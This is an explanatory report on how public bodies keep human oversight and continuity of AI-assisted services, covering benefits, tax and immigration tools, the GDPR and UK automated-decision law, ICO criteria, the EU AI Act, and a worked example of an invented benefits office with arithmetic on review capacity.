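# Human oversight, supplier dependence and continuity of AI in public services

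## What AI does in public services and what keeping control means

Public bodies use artificial intelligence (AI) to read documents, rank cases, recommend decisions and answer questions from the public. The AI component of a service is the part that relies on a trained model, meaning software that has learned its behaviour from data. The service also includes databases, fixed rules and staff. Much of the technology comes from suppliers, the companies whose models, cloud computing or software the service needs to run.

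A public body can lose control of such a service in two ways. The staff meant to correct the AI may be unable to do so in practice, or the service may stop because the AI fails or a supplier withdraws it. Human oversight, the usual remedy for bad outputs, means that people monitor a system, judge its outputs and can change or stop them. It does little to help when the service has stopped, because there are no outputs to judge.

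### What the AI components do

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), for example, uses a language model to process claims for Employment and Support Allowance, a benefit for people whose health limits their work. Claimants describe their condition in a free-text box, and DWP matches the description to its own list of conditions. Before July 2020 caseworkers did this by reading. DWP then brought in software that compared spellings, which turned "Chronic Fatigue" into "Chronic Renal Failure" and got only 35% of conditions right. According to DWP's *Employment and Support Allowance Online Medical Matching*, the official record of the tool, the language model has since raised the figure to 87% on a test of 360 cases, and later to a monthly average of 91.4%. The model turns the claimant's words into 384 numbers, compares them with the conditions on the list and returns the code of the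 closest match. Other software registers the claim with that code. A caseworker then reviews the case, checks the code and decides whether to make an award.

Undated slides from DWP describe a more ambitious system, which reads about 22,000 typed and handwritten letters a day to pick out vulnerable claimants.

Tax authorities use AI mostly to find people who have not paid. In OECD's *From mechanics to machine learning* (2026), a survey of tax administrations, fraud and evasion detection has the strongest uptake, and risk assessment also has a large share. Greece compares satellite images to find buildings that owners never declared, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Used Most in Tax Administrations for Evasion, Fraud Detection* (2025). Tax authorities also use AI to answer questions. The digital assistant of HMRC, the UK tax authority, had over 5.48 million interactions in 2024, and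 62% of them never went on to a human adviser, according to IGC's *Harnessing AI and Data for Tax Administration* (2026). That 62% presumably includes both people who got a right answer and people who gave up.

In immigration, the UK Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC) to suggest what to do next in a case, including enforcement action against migrants. In health, the US Department of Veterans Affairs uses AI at its virtual contact centre to help collect information from patients. There are fewer published examples in employment services. The nearest is a tool on the UK's public register that helps identify schoolchildren at risk of ending up outside education, employment and training. Computer Weekly's *Everything, everywhere, all at once* lists it among tools that influence critical decisions.

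### Rules, predictions, language and actions

Several different technologies hide under the one label, and they go wrong differently.

A fixed rule is a condition written in advance, such as "refuse if declared income exceeds the limit". The same input always gives the same result, and staff can trace it. A fixed rule is not an AI component, though the public may not be able to tell the difference. Eastern Eye, for example, described IPIC as an AI-based tool, while the Home Office told the UK data protection regulator, the ICO, that IPIC belongs to its "Business Rules programme". Fixed rules can do a lot of damage without any machine learning, as Australia's Robodebt scheme did by generating false debts.

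A predictive model learns patterns from past cases and uses them to score or flag new ones, for example by estimating the likelihood that a tax return is false. It will get some cases wrong even when it works as designed, and staff often cannot explain a particular error.

Some language models only compare texts, like the one at DWP. Others write text, such as letters, summaries of files and answers to the public. A wrong answer from a model that writes can read just as well as a right one, so it is harder to spot than a mention of renal failure in a file about tiredness.

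Agents are software that uses a model to choose steps and carry them out, such as opening a record, changing an entry or routing a case. ExecutiveGov's *Is the Federal Workforce Ready for AI Agents?* (2026) reports their use at the Veterans Affairs contact centre and at the US tax authority, the IRS, where they process customer requests. An executive at Salesforce, which supplies the IRS system, said the agents will not pay out money or make final decisions. This is a supplier's description of its own product, so an agency would want to check it against the permissions the agents hold. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) treats prediction, recommendation, decision and execution as separate steps, and notes that limiting what data a system can see does not limit what it can do.

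Most services mix these. The DWP tool joins a language model to ordinary automation, with a person at the end.

### How widely public bodies use AI

The United States publishes one of the fullest counts of AI use in government. Each year the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, collects an inventory of "use cases", meaning specific scenarios in which an agency designs, buys or uses AI to do its work. Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) reports 3,611 across 56 agencies, up 105% from 1,757 in 2024. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) reports a rise of 69% because it starts from a larger 2024 total, which its figures imply was about 2,100.

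Neither percentage is a good measure of how much the government's use of AI has grown. NASA's entries rose from 18 to 425, and its spokeswoman attributed this to changed reporting, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Many entries are also not in service. Brookings found that nearly 60% of the use cases that state their stage are in a pilot or still in development, and FedScoop reports that roughly 9% of the whole inventory has already been retired.

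In other respects the inventory undercounts AI use. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) also lets agencies report twenty everyday uses collectively, including sorting email, summarising long reports and drafting documents. These uses are widespread. An OMB official quoted by FedScoop said that more than three quarters of the major agencies had each given a chatbot to at least 10,000 employees. The inventory also goes out of date quickly. FedScoop's *FBI is using much more AI than what it previously disclosed* (2026) reported that the FBI disclosed 50 uses in January 2026 and by August spoke of 139 approved ones.

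The mix of AI uses matters more than the total to someone who has to keep control of a service. Agencies labelled 445 uses, or 12.3%, as "high-impact", meaning that AI is the principal basis for a decision or action with serious effects. They judged that another 110 looked high-impact but were not. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the "principal basis" wording was extremely narrow. Her criticism is reasonable, because an agency can say of almost any recommendation that a person also looked at the file. At the Social Security Administration, 17 uses, just over half of its list, support service delivery and benefits processing. Contractors were involved in 72% of the deployed uses for which agencies disclosed an origin.

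The UK register is much smaller and more selective. It covers algorithmic tools that significantly influence decisions or interact with the public, according to a ministerial answer (Parallel Parliament, *Government Departments*, 2026). It held 59 records in May 2025 (Data in government, *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government*, 2025) and 125 by April 2026 (*Designing transparency for government AI*). Publication is mandatory for central government, so some of that growth comes from departments registering tools they already had.

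The longest trend is in tax, where 9% of administrations used AI in 2016 and 69% did in 2023, with another 24% putting it in place, according to OECD's *Tax administration then and now* (2025). Adoption is less even across government as a whole. OECD's *Trends and early lessons from the use of AI*, a review of 200 uses, found long-standing rules-based systems, selective machine learning and limited generative AI (models that write text or make images). At 11 US agencies, though, generative AI use cases rose from 32 in 2023 to 282 in 2024, according to *Generative AI Use and Management at Federal Agencies* (2025) by GAO, the audit office of Congress. GAO's chief scientist expects federal use to slow over the next eight to ten months as introductory prices run out, according to ExecutiveGov's *Agencies Urged to Manage AI Costs as Pricing Deals Expire*.

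### Who decides, and who watches

In decision support, a system recommends or ranks options and a person formally decides. In a solely automated decision, no human is meaningfully involved. The law treats the two differently, and tests of human involvement vary by country. Either kind of system can run on fixed rules without AI.

That definition depends heavily on the word "formally". *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by EDPS, the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, describes a risk tool that police in Durham, England, deployed in 2017. It sorted suspects into low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. Officers kept the final say on custody or rehabilitation, but in practice they frequently followed the tool. If a person accepts an output mainly because a machine produced it, the process amounts to automation, and EDPS advises treating a system that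 staff rely on heavily as though it ran on its own. Frequent agreement doesn't prove that officers stopped thinking, since they should often agree with a tool that is usually right. Judging their oversight requires knowing how they handled the tool's mistakes.

Human involvement also comes in different amounts:

- A person approves each case before anything happens. This is the only arrangement in which somebody has the chance to catch every wrong refusal before the letter goes out.
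- A person monitors many cases at once and steps in when something looks wrong. That person catches what the alarms pick up, provided there is time to act.
- A person reviews totals, such as last week's refusal rate. By then the decisions have taken effect, and individual mistakes are invisible unless they add up to a shift in the numbers.

Staff shortages push services down this list. In October 2026 Rudolf Rojas, an IT programme manager at the US Department of Agriculture, called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because the department no longer has the resources. Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* that Rojas wants tools to do the work and report back, with minimal privileges and continuous monitoring. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favoured keeping humans in the loop and said that whoever hands over a dangerous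 tool remains responsible for the consequences. Rojas may well be right about the budget, but monitoring won't necessarily catch the mistakes that case-by-case approval would have caught.

### Two tests of control

Keeping control of a service means passing two tests. The correction test is whether staff can find and change a wrong outcome before it does harm. The continuity test is whether the service can meet its duties without the AI.

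Timing is the hardest part of the correction test. A claimant who wins an appeal after three months has still gone three months without the money, so a good appeals process repairs harm without passing the test. Having someone look at every case is not enough either. The UK government insists that an official reviews each IPIC recommendation. The campaign group Privacy International argues in its *Complaint against the UK’s automated recommendation tools in immigration operations*, filed in August 2025, that unclear guidance and "design nudges" often leave little real human involvement. Both accounts could be true. Judging whether the reviews work would require knowing how many of the wrong recommendations officials change.

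The continuity test covers a service's duties, which are usually narrower than what it currently offers. For example, a benefits office has to pay eligible people on time, but it can probably manage without an overnight chatbot.

DWP could probably manage without its matching tool, but it is harder to tell whether staff can correct the tool's mistakes. The tool has saved 42,500 hours over 780,000 cases since 2020, or a little over three minutes a case. The saving may be larger now that the matching is better, but on these figures caseworkers could go back to reading the text box without much trouble, as long as claims can still reach them. DWP trains staff to check the code, but it also lists the risk that their review might not be meaningful. It planned to have staff verify a sample of live matches, but did not do so because operations "seem to be content" with the accuracy. Elsewhere in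 the same record, DWP states that it constantly analyses accuracy. It does not say in either place how often caseworkers catch a bad match.

The continuity test is clearest when an agency loses a supplier. When the Trump administration ordered agencies to stop using products from the AI company Anthropic in 2026, the State Department's internal chatbot could drop one model and carry on with others. But two NASA chatbots had no obvious substitute, according to FedScoop's *NASA chatbots, Treasury coding, OPM drafting*.

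Public inventories don't settle either question. For deployed high-impact uses, OMB asks about operator training, appeals and a fail-safe against significant harm, but the inventory has no field for whether the service could run without the AI. Brookings found that more than 85% of deployed high-impact uses lack some of the required risk information.

### The example benefits office

The calculations below use an invented benefits office, with made-up round figures that readers can check by hand. The office's AI component reads claimants' documents and recommends granting or refusing each claim.

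| Feature of the office | Figure |
|---|---|
| Claims received | 10,000 a week |
| Wrong recommendations | 5%, or 500 a week |
| Caseworkers | 50, with 35 working hours each |
| Total working time | 1,750 hours a week |
| Time to review one recommendation | 6 minutes |
| Time to decide one claim without AI | 30 minutes |

Reviewing every recommendation takes 10,000 × 6 minutes, or 1,000 hours. The office has 1,750 hours, so caseworkers have time to look at each claim before a decision goes out. If they also have the authority to change recommendations and the skill to find nearly all of the 500 wrong ones, the office comes close to passing the correction test. A manager who read only weekly totals would save most of those hours but miss nearly all the errors, because the refusal rate can stay steady even with 500 mistakes every week.

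Now suppose the AI stops. Deciding 10,000 claims by hand would take 5,000 hours, but the caseworkers have only 1,750, enough to decide 3,500. The other 6,500 claimants wait, and 10,000 more arrive the next week. The office would need 143 caseworkers to keep up, so it fails the continuity test badly, even with the same careful staff.

With 150 caseworkers, the position can reverse. They have 5,250 hours a week, enough to decide every claim without the AI. But if they habitually approve whatever the AI recommends, all 500 wrong recommendations become decisions each week for as long as it is running.

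## Deciding which decisions need a person

Caseworkers in the example benefits office spend 1,000 hours a week checking every recommendation. Much of that time goes on claims nobody would dispute, while a claimant with a complicated history gets the same six minutes as everyone else. So the office has reason to ask which decisions need a person, and at what point.

### Five arrangements

A public body can divide the work between its staff and an AI component in five main ways:

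- With no automation, staff decide every case themselves and see no recommendation.
- Under case-by-case approval, the AI recommends and a person decides each case before anything takes effect.
- With automatic grants, the system approves claims by itself, and a person decides every claim it would have refused.
- Under review on request, the system decides every case, and a person looks again if the claimant asks.
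- With monitoring of totals, the system decides every case, and staff watch only the overall figures.

An office can combine these arrangements, and probably should, because one system usually produces several kinds of decision. An office that grants claims automatically needs to define a grant carefully, because an award at a lower rate than the claimant asked for is partly a refusal, and an award with the wrong start date can cost someone months of money. Automatic grants protect claimants only if the system pays everything they asked for or passes the case to a person.

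### Grounds for choosing

Whether a decision needs a person depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and whether anyone could undo it. Reversing a decision is easier than reversing its effects. A benefits office can pay arrears to a claimant it wrongly refused, but the arrears won't bring back a flat they lost in the meantime.

Canada's federal government bases its requirements for human involvement on the impact of a decision. The Treasury Board's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires departments to complete a questionnaire that places each system on one of four impact levels, from level I for reversible and brief effects to level IV for irreversible and perpetual ones. At levels I and II the system may decide without direct human involvement, while at levels III and IV a human must make the final decision. The directive also applies to systems that only assist an official,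 so a department can't avoid it by having a caseworker make the final decision. Amendments made in June 2025 gave existing systems until 24 June 2026 to comply.

High volume is the usual argument for automating decisions, because human review of ten thousand claims a week is expensive. It also increases the harm a faulty model can do. A caseworker who misreads a rule harms only her own claimants, whereas a model with the same fault harms every caseworker's claimants. High volume is therefore a good reason to automate only when mistakes are easy to fix.

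Some decisions also need discretion. If the law requires an official to judge whether a claimant had a good reason for missing an appointment, the file may not contain the answer, and a model trained on past cases will mostly reproduce earlier officials' judgements. German administrative procedure law allows an authority to issue a fully automated decision only where legislation permits it and the decision involves neither discretion nor a margin of judgement.

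The last ground is whether the person affected can complain. Review on request depends on claimants noticing the mistake, understanding it and having the energy to contest it. Someone who is ill or reads the language badly may be unable to do any of this. People who gain from an error have no reason to report it, so review on request finds almost no claims granted in error.

When these grounds conflict, severity should normally outweigh volume, because an office can hire people to handle more cases but can't undo the harm of an eviction.

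### Grants and refusals in the example benefits office

The office's caseworkers have 1,750 hours a week. Suppose that each week the AI recommends 7,000 grants and 3,000 refusals, and gets 5% of each wrong. If no one corrected the errors, 350 people would receive money they don't qualify for, and 150 would wrongly receive nothing.

| Arrangement | Hours a week | The 150 wrong refusals | The 350 wrong grants |
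|---|---|---|---|
| No automation | 5,000 | Do not arise, though staff make their own mistakes | Do not arise, though staff make their own mistakes |
| Case-by-case approval | 1,000 | Staff can catch them before the letters go out | Staff can catch them before payment |
| Automatic grants, six-minute review of refusals | 300 | Staff can catch them before the letters go out | The office pays them all |
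| Review on request, if 300 refused claimants ask and each review takes 30 minutes | 150 | All go out, and staff can correct only those whose claimants ask | The office pays them all |
| Monitoring of totals | Very few | All go out | The office pays them all |

A wrong refusal can leave someone without money for food or rent. A wrong grant mostly costs the office money, although it can hurt the claimant later if the office demands repayment. This is a reason to let the system approve claims automatically but have a person decide the refusals.

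The arrangement also frees a lot of time. Deciding 3,000 claims from scratch, at 30 minutes each, takes 1,500 hours. The office could therefore have a caseworker decide every proposed refusal from the claimant's documents, without reading the AI's reasons, and still have 250 hours left to check 2,500 of the grants. However, caseworkers will know that the AI proposed refusing every claim in their queue, unless the office mixes in some claims that the AI would have granted.

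Review on request seems to take less work, but if only one in five of the 150 wrongly refused claimants asks for it, the office corrects at most 30 mistakes and the other 120 people remain wrongly refused.

Automatic grants can also treat people unequally and invite fraud. People whose documents are easy for the model to read get their money overnight, while everyone else waits for a caseworker. The two groups may differ by language or disability. In August 2020 the UK Home Office dropped a tool that sorted visa applicants into green, amber and red, partly by nationality, after campaigners challenged it in court. Applicants marked green had faced less scrutiny. Fraudsters can also learn what kind of claim the system approves.

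### Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by legislation with suitable safeguards, or based on the person's explicit consent. A benefits office would normally have to rely on legislation. There is a further restriction on using health and other sensitive data in these decisions.

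Article 22 of the GDPR can still apply when a person signs off the decision, following a ruling by the EU's Court of Justice in December 2023. The case concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency that calculates how likely people are to repay. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that the banks made the decisions. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise the law would have had a gap, because the bank could not explain the score and the agency, which could, would have had no duty to do so.

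A supplier's risk score could count as the decision in the same way if caseworkers rely on it heavily enough. The court did not specify how heavily, so public bodies have to establish how much their own staff rely on the score in practice. An Austrian court considered this question in September 2025, in a case about the public employment service's scoring of jobseekers. According to Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026), a law firm's report for London's councils, the factors that counted against a finding of sole automation included training advisers to make independent assessments, routine human scrutiny of results, and discussing outcomes with the people concerned.

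In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22, mainly to loosen the exception for contracts. This would make little difference to a benefits office. Article 22 still restricted automated decisions in October 2026, when *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) linked it to a fine of 825 million euros against Uber.

### The looser UK rules

The UK now generally allows organisations to make solely automated decisions, defined as those taken with "no meaningful human involvement", if they have safeguards. They must give people information about the decision and let them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the outcome. These rules are in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR, which replaced Article 22 on 5 February 2026, when the relevant part of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* came fully into force.

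The government's summary of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* describes its rules on automated decisions as "a more permissive framework". Public Law Project, a legal charity, objected while the bill was in Parliament that it removed people's right not to have computers make significant decisions about them. Both descriptions are fair. Public bodies used to have a legal incentive to involve a person, because doing so took them outside the prohibition on fully automated decisions. Now they can often rely on their public task as the legal basis for deciding automatically, and the law firm Shoosmiths concludes that the incentive no longer holds.

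Article 22B restricts solely automated decisions based "entirely or partly" on special category data, which includes information about health, ethnic origin and religious beliefs. One doctor's letter that feeds into the decision is enough for the restriction to apply. A benefits office can then fully automate the decision only if the claimant explicitly consents, or if there is a substantial public interest and the decision is either necessary for a contract or required or authorised by law. Consent is a weak basis because a claimant who needs the money is hardly free to refuse.

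The rules also apply to automatic grants. Article 22A covers any decision with a legal effect, good or bad, whereas the parallel provision for law enforcement covers only adverse effects. An office that grants claims automatically must therefore still tell claimants about the decision and let them contest it, even if few ever do.

The boundary is less clear for fixed rules. Under the draft guidance the ICO published in March 2026, a system that only applies a rule already set by a human is not making a decision of its own. The draft's example of a business that accepts some payment cards and rejects others is harmless, but an agency running something like Robodebt might argue that its formula was also such a rule. That argument is probably wrong, because working out a person's debt from their income involves evaluating personal information, which the draft counts as a decision. The final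 version would be more useful if it addressed this case directly.

Article 22D also lets a minister make regulations, with Parliament's approval, on what does and does not count as meaningful human involvement. A future government could use this power to accept a fairly minimal form of review as meaningful, or to rule one out.

### The ICO's five criteria

Until such regulations exist, the fullest official account of meaningful involvement is the ICO's draft guidance chapter *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026), where ADM means automated decision-making. It lists five things that the person involved should do or have. They are easier to judge when applied to the example office.

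- The person should review the decision at a point where the review can affect the outcome. If the letters go out overnight and caseworkers read the files next morning, the office fails.
- The person should be able to influence the outcome. A screen with an "approve" button and no other option would not allow this.
- The person should have discretion and authority to alter the decision. A caseworker may have a button for overrides, meaning departures from the AI's recommendation, but if she needs a manager's signature each time she uses it, her authority is doubtful.
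- The person should have the training and qualifications to understand the system's logic, outputs, limitations and risks. This is demanding where the AI is a language model whose errors even its supplier can't always explain.
- The person should take into account the data and factors behind the decision. Six minutes may be enough to do this for a two-page claim and far too little for a thick medical file.

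The ICO wants the person to apply these criteria to every decision, so it rejects occasional spot checks. If the office's caseworkers check 1,000 of the 10,000 claims, the other 9,000 are still solely automated, because no person was involved in them. This seems to be the right reading of the law, which concerns each person's decision. Managers can still use a random sample to estimate how often the system goes wrong, so the office has good reason to keep sampling even though it doesn't change the legal status of the unchecked claims. Designing the system or typing in the claimant's data doesn't count as human involvement either.

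The criteria have a weakness in that they mostly cover the reviewer's position and include little about results. A trained caseworker with full authority and the file in front of her could approve all 500 wrong recommendations, and the office could still plausibly argue that it met the criteria. The Austrian court's factors have the same limitation. Organisations appear to struggle to meet even these criteria. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026), which accompanies the draft, cites evidence that they implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

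No final version of the guidance seems to have appeared by late November 2026. The consultation closed on 29 May, and Mondaq's *The UK ICO’s New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* reported that the final text would follow in the summer, but the list of guidance in development on ICO's *Technology* page gives winter 2026. A new body, the Information Commission, took over the ICO's functions on 30 September, as DCMS's *Information Commission succeeds the ICO as UK's data protection regulator* (2026) announced. Its report on online advertising, ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), still described the guidance as forthcoming on 13 November, as did a later news round-up by the Society for Computers & Law.

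Public bodies therefore have a draft written for the new law and a finished version written for the old one, which the regulator will withdraw once it finalises the draft. The draft is the better guide. Its central point is that some human involvement doesn't necessarily take a decision outside the rules. That point looks stable, because the advertising report repeats it, according to Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*.

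Since 12 May 2026, the regulator has had a legal duty to write a code of practice on AI and automated decisions. Courts will have to take the code into account where it is relevant, but Mondaq does not expect it to take effect until 2027.

### Involvement before a decision, intervention after it

ICO's *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026) warns against confusing two similar terms in the UK rules. Human involvement happens while the organisation is making the decision, and it determines whether the decision is solely automated. Human intervention happens after a solely automated decision, when the person affected asks for someone to review it.

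Like an appeal, intervention comes too late to pass the correction test. The organisation must act on a request within one month, or three if the case is complex. Also, only people who ask for intervention get it. Spot checks don't satisfy the duty either, because the claimant must be able to start the review.

Automated decisions that get only a token review from caseworkers are still solely automated in law. An office that mistakes such review for real involvement never tells claimants that they can ask for a person to reconsider. A cautious office would offer this after every refusal, even if it thinks its caseworkers' review is meaningful.

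Shoosmiths explain that people have a general right to object when a public body relies on its public task as the legal basis for using their data, and that the body must then stop unless it can show compelling grounds to continue. This right applies even where a caseworker genuinely makes the decision. Someone has to consider the objection, although that person may end up reviewing the practice as a whole and not the individual's case.

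### The AI Act and the US memorandum

The EU's AI Act bases its oversight requirements on the type of system. Its high-risk list includes AI that public authorities use to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce or revoke them. A caseworker's signature doesn't by itself remove a system from the list. Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it. They must be able to override it, stop it and stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output without checking it. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Article 27 requires public bodies to assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first use, and to describe their oversight measures and what they will do if the risks materialise.

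None of these three articles applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law that came into force in July postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses on the list and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act as passed in 2024 also gave public authorities until August 2030 to make their existing systems comply. For now, the main rules on automated decisions in a European benefits office come from the GDPR.

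US federal agencies follow memorandum M-25-21, which OMB issued in April 2025. For high-impact uses, it requires testing before deployment, an impact assessment, continued monitoring, training for operators and suitable human oversight. It also requires timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet these requirements or stop using the AI, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. The memorandum is an instruction to agencies and does not give someone whose claim is refused a right to sue.

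The narrow "principal basis" wording lets agencies avoid the high-impact category, much as an organisation can avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by citing a human reviewer. In both systems, claimants can lose protections they would have had without a reviewer, even if the reviewer does very little. Canada's directive and the AI Act handle this better because their duties depend on the system's role in the decision and still apply when a person signs it.

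### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

The legal scholar and computer scientist Ben Green thinks policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms have a more basic problem than loopholes. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 such policies. Some restrict solely automated decisions, some stress that officials may depart from the algorithm, and some demand that human input be meaningful. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, but Green argues that research on how reviewers behave suggests they mostly can't.

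If Green is right about that, oversight policies do harm as well as failing to help. He says they legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can adopt a questionable algorithm and answer its critics by pointing to the human in charge, and the supplier can call its product mere advice. When something goes wrong, a caseworker who had a few minutes and little power takes the blame, and the people who chose the system escape it.

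He proposes to move the burden to the institution, in two stages. An agency must first justify using an algorithm for the decision at all and give empirical evidence that its proposed oversight will work. The public must then be able to review this justification, and it must be approved through a democratic process, before the agency may adopt the algorithm.

There is still a good case for keeping a human check. Even a mediocre reviewer catches some mistakes. A caseworker can also phone the claimant and learn something that was never in the file and that an approval process two years earlier could not have uncovered. Institutional oversight can become a formality as easily as case review can. M-25-21 requires impact assessments and testing, yet Brookings found that most deployed high-impact uses lacked some of the required risk information.

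Whether a weak check is worth having also depends on what else staff could do with the time. In the 1,000 hours that the example office needs to review everything, caseworkers could instead decide 2,000 randomly chosen claims from scratch. About 100 of those claims would have had wrong recommendations, and on the generous assumption that caseworkers decide them all correctly, they would correct 100 mistakes. Reviewing everything would correct more of the 500 wrong recommendations only if the detection rate, the share of wrong recommendations that reviewers correct, were above 20%. Below that rate, the office would do better to have caseworkers decide the 2,000 claims from scratch. But the remaining 8,000 decisions would then be solely automated, which might be unlawful where they use health data.

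Green's demand for evidence still holds. He only proposes to stop counting human review as a safeguard until someone has shown that it works, and an agency that can't say what errors its reviewers catch has no good answer to him. His claim about legitimation is harder to establish. It implies that agencies would hesitate to automate if they couldn't point to a human reviewer, but the UK has decided to permit more solely automated decisions, which suggests that governments may go ahead anyway.

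The two positions differ most over services that already run on AI, where there is no evidence on whether the human check works. In these services, the agency should keep the check while testing it, because removing it immediately exposes claimants to the AI's errors. For a new system, the agency can wait and should follow Green's order of work.

### A procedure for choosing

The grounds, the law and Green's demand for justification fit together in a sequence that a public body can follow before it buys or extends a system:

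1. List the decisions the system would affect, separated by outcome. Full grants, reduced awards, refusals and penalties each need their own answer.
2. Justify using AI for each one, in comparison with staff deciding alone and with a fixed rule. If the case is weak, stop there.
3. Write down what a mistake would do to the person, how soon the harm would become permanent, and who would notice.
4. Give a person every decision that needs discretion. Also give a person every decision where a mistake is severe and hard to undo, and make sure the review comes before the decision takes effect.
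5. Use review on request for what is left only if the people affected can realistically complain. Where they can't or won't, have staff check a random sample, and treat monitoring of totals as an addition to it.
6. Multiply the cases by the time that a proper review takes. If the hours don't fit, hire staff or take on fewer automated cases. Shortening the review until it fits defeats its purpose.
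7. Check the result against the law, especially for health data, and tell people how to reach a human.
8. Test the proposed review before launch, publish the reasons for the choice, and name someone outside the project who can refuse approval. Reopen the decision when the model, the rules or the claimants change.

In the example office, caseworkers follow the procedure and decide all 3,000 proposed refusals from scratch, which takes 1,500 hours. Suppose that 2,000 of the 7,000 proposed grants rest partly on medical evidence, and that no legislation authorises the office to decide those cases automatically. Caseworkers have to review them before payment, which takes 200 hours at six minutes each. That leaves 50 hours, enough to check 500 of the 5,000 grants that the system pays by itself. The 50 caseworkers are then fully occupied, with no allowance for illness or for claimants who ask for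 a review.

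## Designing the reviewer's job

A capable caseworker with full legal power to decide a claim can still miss an error in the system's recommendation because she has forty more files to finish that day or a manager who dislikes overrides. The office controls her workload and how managers treat overrides, and it can settle most of the details of her job before the system goes live.

### The four conditions

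Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the purpose of oversight, which they take to be reducing risk. They argue that a person can do this if, and only if, four conditions hold:

- **Causal power.** She can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A stop button that doesn't work gives her only a "pseudo-option", and so does an override that nobody acts on.
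- **Epistemic access.** She knows enough about the situation to recognise a risk and to know which action would reduce it.
- **Self-control.** She can choose a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does work so dull that her mind wanders.
- **Fitting intentions.** She wants to reduce the risk, while giving proper weight to other people's interests.

EDPS adopted these conditions in its September 2025 paper but changed the third, which Sterz and colleagues define in terms of attention and state of mind, to agency. This means that the person must be able to override the system when appropriate. EDPS adds that people have agency only if they don't fear what their employer will do when they use it. An office needs both versions, because a caseworker must be alert enough to notice a mistake and unafraid to override the system.

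Sterz and colleagues also require the first three conditions for moral responsibility. On their account, a caseworker who had ten seconds per file and no access to the documents isn't responsible for the errors she missed, but whoever gave her only ten seconds probably is. This is a more exact version of Ben Green's complaint that caseworkers take the blame for systems other people chose.

The conditions come from conceptual analysis and don't specify how much of each is enough. An office can't use them to predict how many errors its reviewers will catch, but it can use them to find gaps in a job description. It first has to name the error it wants the reviewer to catch. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) offers a template for this and fills it in for a system that scores recorded job interviews, where the risk is that the system may rate some applicants below their real suitability. A benefits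 office could enter "refuses people because it misread medical evidence", whereas "makes mistakes" would be too vague to use.

Each condition then becomes a set of choices about staffing, authority, the interface and targets:

| Condition | What the office has to provide | How it commonly goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Means to intervene | A screen on which the caseworker can change the outcome, the amount and the start date, and a letter that waits until she has finished | The only options are "approve" and "refer to manager" |
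| Access to information | The claimant's own documents next to the recommendation, time to read them, and training on the system's known errors | She sees a score and a summary |
| Agency and attention | Authority to override without a second signature, and enough breaks and variety to stay alert | Her manager questions every override, or she approves files for seven hours without a pause |
| Fitting intentions | Targets that reward correct decisions | The office ranks staff by files closed |

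### The Polish profiling system

Poland's labour offices formally allowed staff to override a computer's recommendations but made it hard to do so. The system was a set of scored questions and used no AI, so the case is evidence about how staff treat computer recommendations in general.

Between 2014 and 2019 every office had to place each unemployed person in one of three categories, or "profiles". Money was short. In 2011 fewer than 13 in every 100 registered unemployed people had received any training, subsidised work or similar help, according to Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur (2025), in *Politics and algorithmic articulation of law*. The profile determined who could apply for it:

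- Profile I was for people likely to find work quickly. They could use job placement, and a few other services if an adviser could justify them.
- Profile II was for people who needed help and seemed likely to benefit. They could apply for the widest range of support, but could lose all their entitlements if they didn't cooperate.
- Profile III was for people with serious difficulties, such as chronic illness, disability or addiction. They didn't have to look for work, and they had no right to the regular programmes. Special programmes existed for them on paper but were hardly available.

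About two thirds of people ended up in profile II, around 30% in profile III and between 2% and 5% in profile I, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

The software used answers to 24 questions. Eight answers came from existing records, and an adviser asked the other 16 questions in an interview, choosing the closest reply from a preset list. Each answer, or combination of answers, earned between 0 and 8 points. The software weighted the points, added them into two totals, called "distance from the labour market" and "readiness to enter or return", and compared the totals with fixed cut-offs. The ministry kept the formula secret. It had tuned the formula to put 60% of people in profile II and 20% in each of the other two, and later changed these targets to 70% and 15%. A person's profile therefore depended on how the ministry had decided to spread the money as well as on their answers.

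Advisers made the final decision, but they rarely overrode the software. AlgorithmWatch cites early statistics showing that they changed just under 1% of results, while Sztandar-Sztanderska and Mazur put corrections at below 4%. The first figure covers only the early period, so the two may well be consistent.

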